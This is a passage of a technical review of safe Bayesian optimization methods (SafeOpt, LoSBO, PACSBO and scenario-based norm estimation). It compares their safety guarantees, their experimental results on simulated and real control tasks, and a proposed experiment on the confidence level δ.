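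Unsafe options can also raise the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a number *a* at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing if *a* = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if *a* = 1.0001. A reward based on this distance changes extremely fast around *a* = 1, so its norm over the whole range is very high, even if the reward changes gently among the safe settings. A norm bound that covers the unsafe settings then makes the search too cautious among the safe ones.

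A correct norm bound does not keep SafeOpt safe if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues used a kernel whose length scale, which sets how quickly the modelled function varies, was four times the true value. They report that SafeOpt, despite its supposedly valid β, made unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. The two figures cannot both be correct, because the average across functions cannot exceed the rate on the worst one. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

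### Certifying options without a norm bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, certifies options using only the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at x′ gives the result y, LoSBO certifies every option x for which

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's test with y − E in place of the lower end of the confidence interval. The true value at x′ is at least y − E because the measurement error is at most E.

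If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial, and this guarantee involves no δ. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next trial from the certified set, but a mistake in that model cannot make the trial unsafe. The searcher can therefore tune β freely, even during the run.

LoSBO performed best of the five versions, even though its guarantee is stricter than SafeOpt's. It did so partly because it subtracts much less before certifying a neighbour. With uniform noise, Fiedler and colleagues set E to 0.02, whereas SafeOpt with the correct norm bound subtracts more than 1.0 after its first trial. LoSBO also chose trials more optimistically, because it used β = 2. It stayed ahead on rougher functions, where both methods did slightly worse.

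LoSBO has several disadvantages in return:

- **No guarantee of finding the reachable optimum.** SafeOpt's proof needs the same intervals to choose trials and to certify options, so it does not carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some functions, though they never saw this happen.
- **Little benefit from repeated trials.** LoSBO certifies options from one result at a time and does not average the noise away. Repeating a trial enlarges the certified set only if the new result is higher than the earlier ones.
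- **A need for bounded noise.** Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If the searcher sets E at four standard deviations, a result will be too high by more than E about once in 30,000 trials.
- **A need to know L.** An estimate from trials is not enough, because those trials would already have to be safe.

E also affects which options LoSBO can reach. Fiedler and colleagues set E to 0.02, twice the true noise limit, to prevent false alarms, in which a safe option gives a result below the threshold and triggers an emergency stop. With this setting, LoSBO cannot certify an option with a margin below 0.01, however many trials it runs.

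Fiedler and colleagues argue that L is easier to judge than the norm, because it is the steepest slope of the function. Engineers can sometimes work it out from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues reply that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. The experiments do not settle this disagreement, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, so LoSBO achieved its 90.90% with almost perfect knowledge of L.

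Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of options. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant without a grid, performed slightly worse than LoSBO in a test with one setting but better than SafeOpt with the correct norm bound.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm bound but estimate it during the search. The simplest estimate is the norm of the posterior mean, but this tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate, so a search that relied on it would be overconfident.

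Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) addressed this problem in *PACSBO* by training a neural network to predict a function's norm from the norm of the posterior mean and the density of the trials. The network was trained on artificial functions with known norms. The algorithm checks each prediction against random functions that fit the results so far, and accepts it only if it exceeds their average norm plus an allowance for sampling error. If the prediction fails, the algorithm generates more random functions and checks again. If it still fails, the algorithm multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

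In a test on a function with a true norm of 1, the check required a norm bound of at least 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO may therefore be very cautious at the start, when the certified set is small and expanding it matters most. To reduce this caution, the algorithm also estimates separate norms for smaller areas around past trials.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues applies the scenario approach to the norm:

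1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far, allowing for noise.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts the norms by size.
3. It sets aside some of the largest norms, as many as the permitted error rate allows, and uses the largest remaining one as B.
4. If a neural network predicts a higher norm, the algorithm sets aside fewer norms or uses the prediction itself.

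In this method, requiring more confidence can raise B itself. Tokmak and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that B would be too low, with 99% confidence in the procedure, which let the method set aside roughly 80 of the 1,000 norms. With a 1% chance, it could have set aside only two, so B would usually have been higher.

Their settings give a weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's with a known norm. With 99% confidence, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. In a test on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimated norm was too low for only two.

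Another experiment compared the new method with SafeOpt on a function whose true norm was 5. With B = 25, SafeOpt did not find the best option in the available trials, and with B = 1 it made unsafe trials. The new method stayed safe and found the best option.

Six simulated control tasks gave similar results. Tokmak and colleagues trained a controller for each task, changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing, and then tuned between one and eight corrections to the controller. Their method improved the reward in every task without a failure. SafeOpt often failed with a low norm bound, and mostly explored little or stopped early with a high one. In the tasks with six and eight corrections, it hardly explored even with the low bound, because its grid was too coarse. So a search can get stuck for reasons other than too strict a confidence requirement.

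Both methods depend on random functions that resemble the unknown function. PACSBO assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as high as the true norm. The 2025 method assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Like a norm bound, these are assumptions about the unknown function, but the resulting estimate can change as data arrive.

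The 2026 method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* avoids the norm by taking its confidence intervals directly from random functions. In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. After 20 trials, the pole swung much less than at the start, and no trial broke either limit.

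PACSBO and the 2025 method also ran on a real Furuta pendulum without a failure, for 15 and 30 trials respectively. These tests show that the methods can improve a real controller, but so few trials cannot confirm a low failure rate. None of the three teams compared its method with a less cautious one on the pendulum, so the results do not show how much the safety rules reduced performance.

### When a stricter confidence level improved the result

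In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) found that a stricter confidence level could improve performance. In their simulation, a robot arm had to push a box into a slot on a shelf. The slot left 8.75 millimetres free on each side of the box, but the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 millimetres.

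At each step, the controller compared 64 possible movements and simulated each one for 16 possible slot positions. It penalized a movement if the average safety margin in the worst cases was negative. That average covered the worst eight of the 16 cases at a confidence level of 0.50, the worst two at 0.90 and only the worst one at 0.95.

| Confidence level | Successful trials | Trials with a collision |
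|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 0 of 11 |
| 0.95 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0 of 11 |

Caution helped because a collision could end the attempt. In one trial at the lowest level, the box hit the shelf and the arm withdrew without placing it. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiment, an unsafe trial did not stop the run, so preventing failures could not improve performance this way.

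Fewer collisions do not explain the whole improvement, though. Neither of the two stricter levels had any collisions, yet 0.95 had one more success than 0.90. With 11 trials per level, a difference of one success could easily be chance. Even the difference between six and nine successes is weak evidence that the level matters, because a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 36% of the time if the level had no effect.

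Enwerem and colleagues also raised a second confidence level along with the first. The second level made the controller avoid movements that might perform very badly, so the improvement could have come from either one. Stricter levels also did not always bring the box closer to its target, with an average final distance of 123 millimetres at 0.50, 101 at 0.90 and 132 at 0.95.

The task also favours strict confidence levels more than safe search does. The robot had a rough estimate of the slot's position and could always move towards it, because the controller penalized risky movements but did not forbid them. SafeOpt is not allowed to try an option that has not been certified safe, so a stricter confidence level can stop it from ever reaching a better option.

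### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured how changing δ alone affects the value of the solution. Fiedler and colleagues kept δ at 0.01 and changed the norm bound or the method. The tests of PACSBO used a single confidence of 0.9, and those of the 2025 method used δ = 0.01. The earlier experiment on a simulated control problem with two state variables did vary δ alone, but it measured the size of the certified set, not the value of the best option in it.

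A better experiment would use some functions with wide safety margins everywhere between the seed and the best option, some with a hazardous gap, and some with a narrow pass of known margin. Every run would use the same kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, noise and number of trials, while δ would range from 0.1 to one in a million. Because the researchers would know the whole function, they could report the separation loss, the certification loss and the search error separately. They could also test the theoretical predictions that, as δ falls, loss grows gradually with wide margins, separation loss stays the same with a gap, and loss rises suddenly at a narrow pass.

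The experiment would need a realistic norm bound B. With B = 10 and uniform noise, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises β by only about 2% after the first trial, so the effect might be almost undetectable. Repeating the experiment with several values of B would test whether δ matters more when B is small.

The number of runs also limits which failure rates the experiment could check. About 3,000 runs without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, and about three million to show the same for one in a million. Fiedler and colleagues ran each version 10,000 times per function, enough to check rates down to about 0.03%. But SafeOpt with the correct norm bound had no failures even at δ = 0.01, so a smaller δ could not have reduced them. To find out how much performance is lost for each failure avoided, researchers would also have to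 lower β directly until failures appear.
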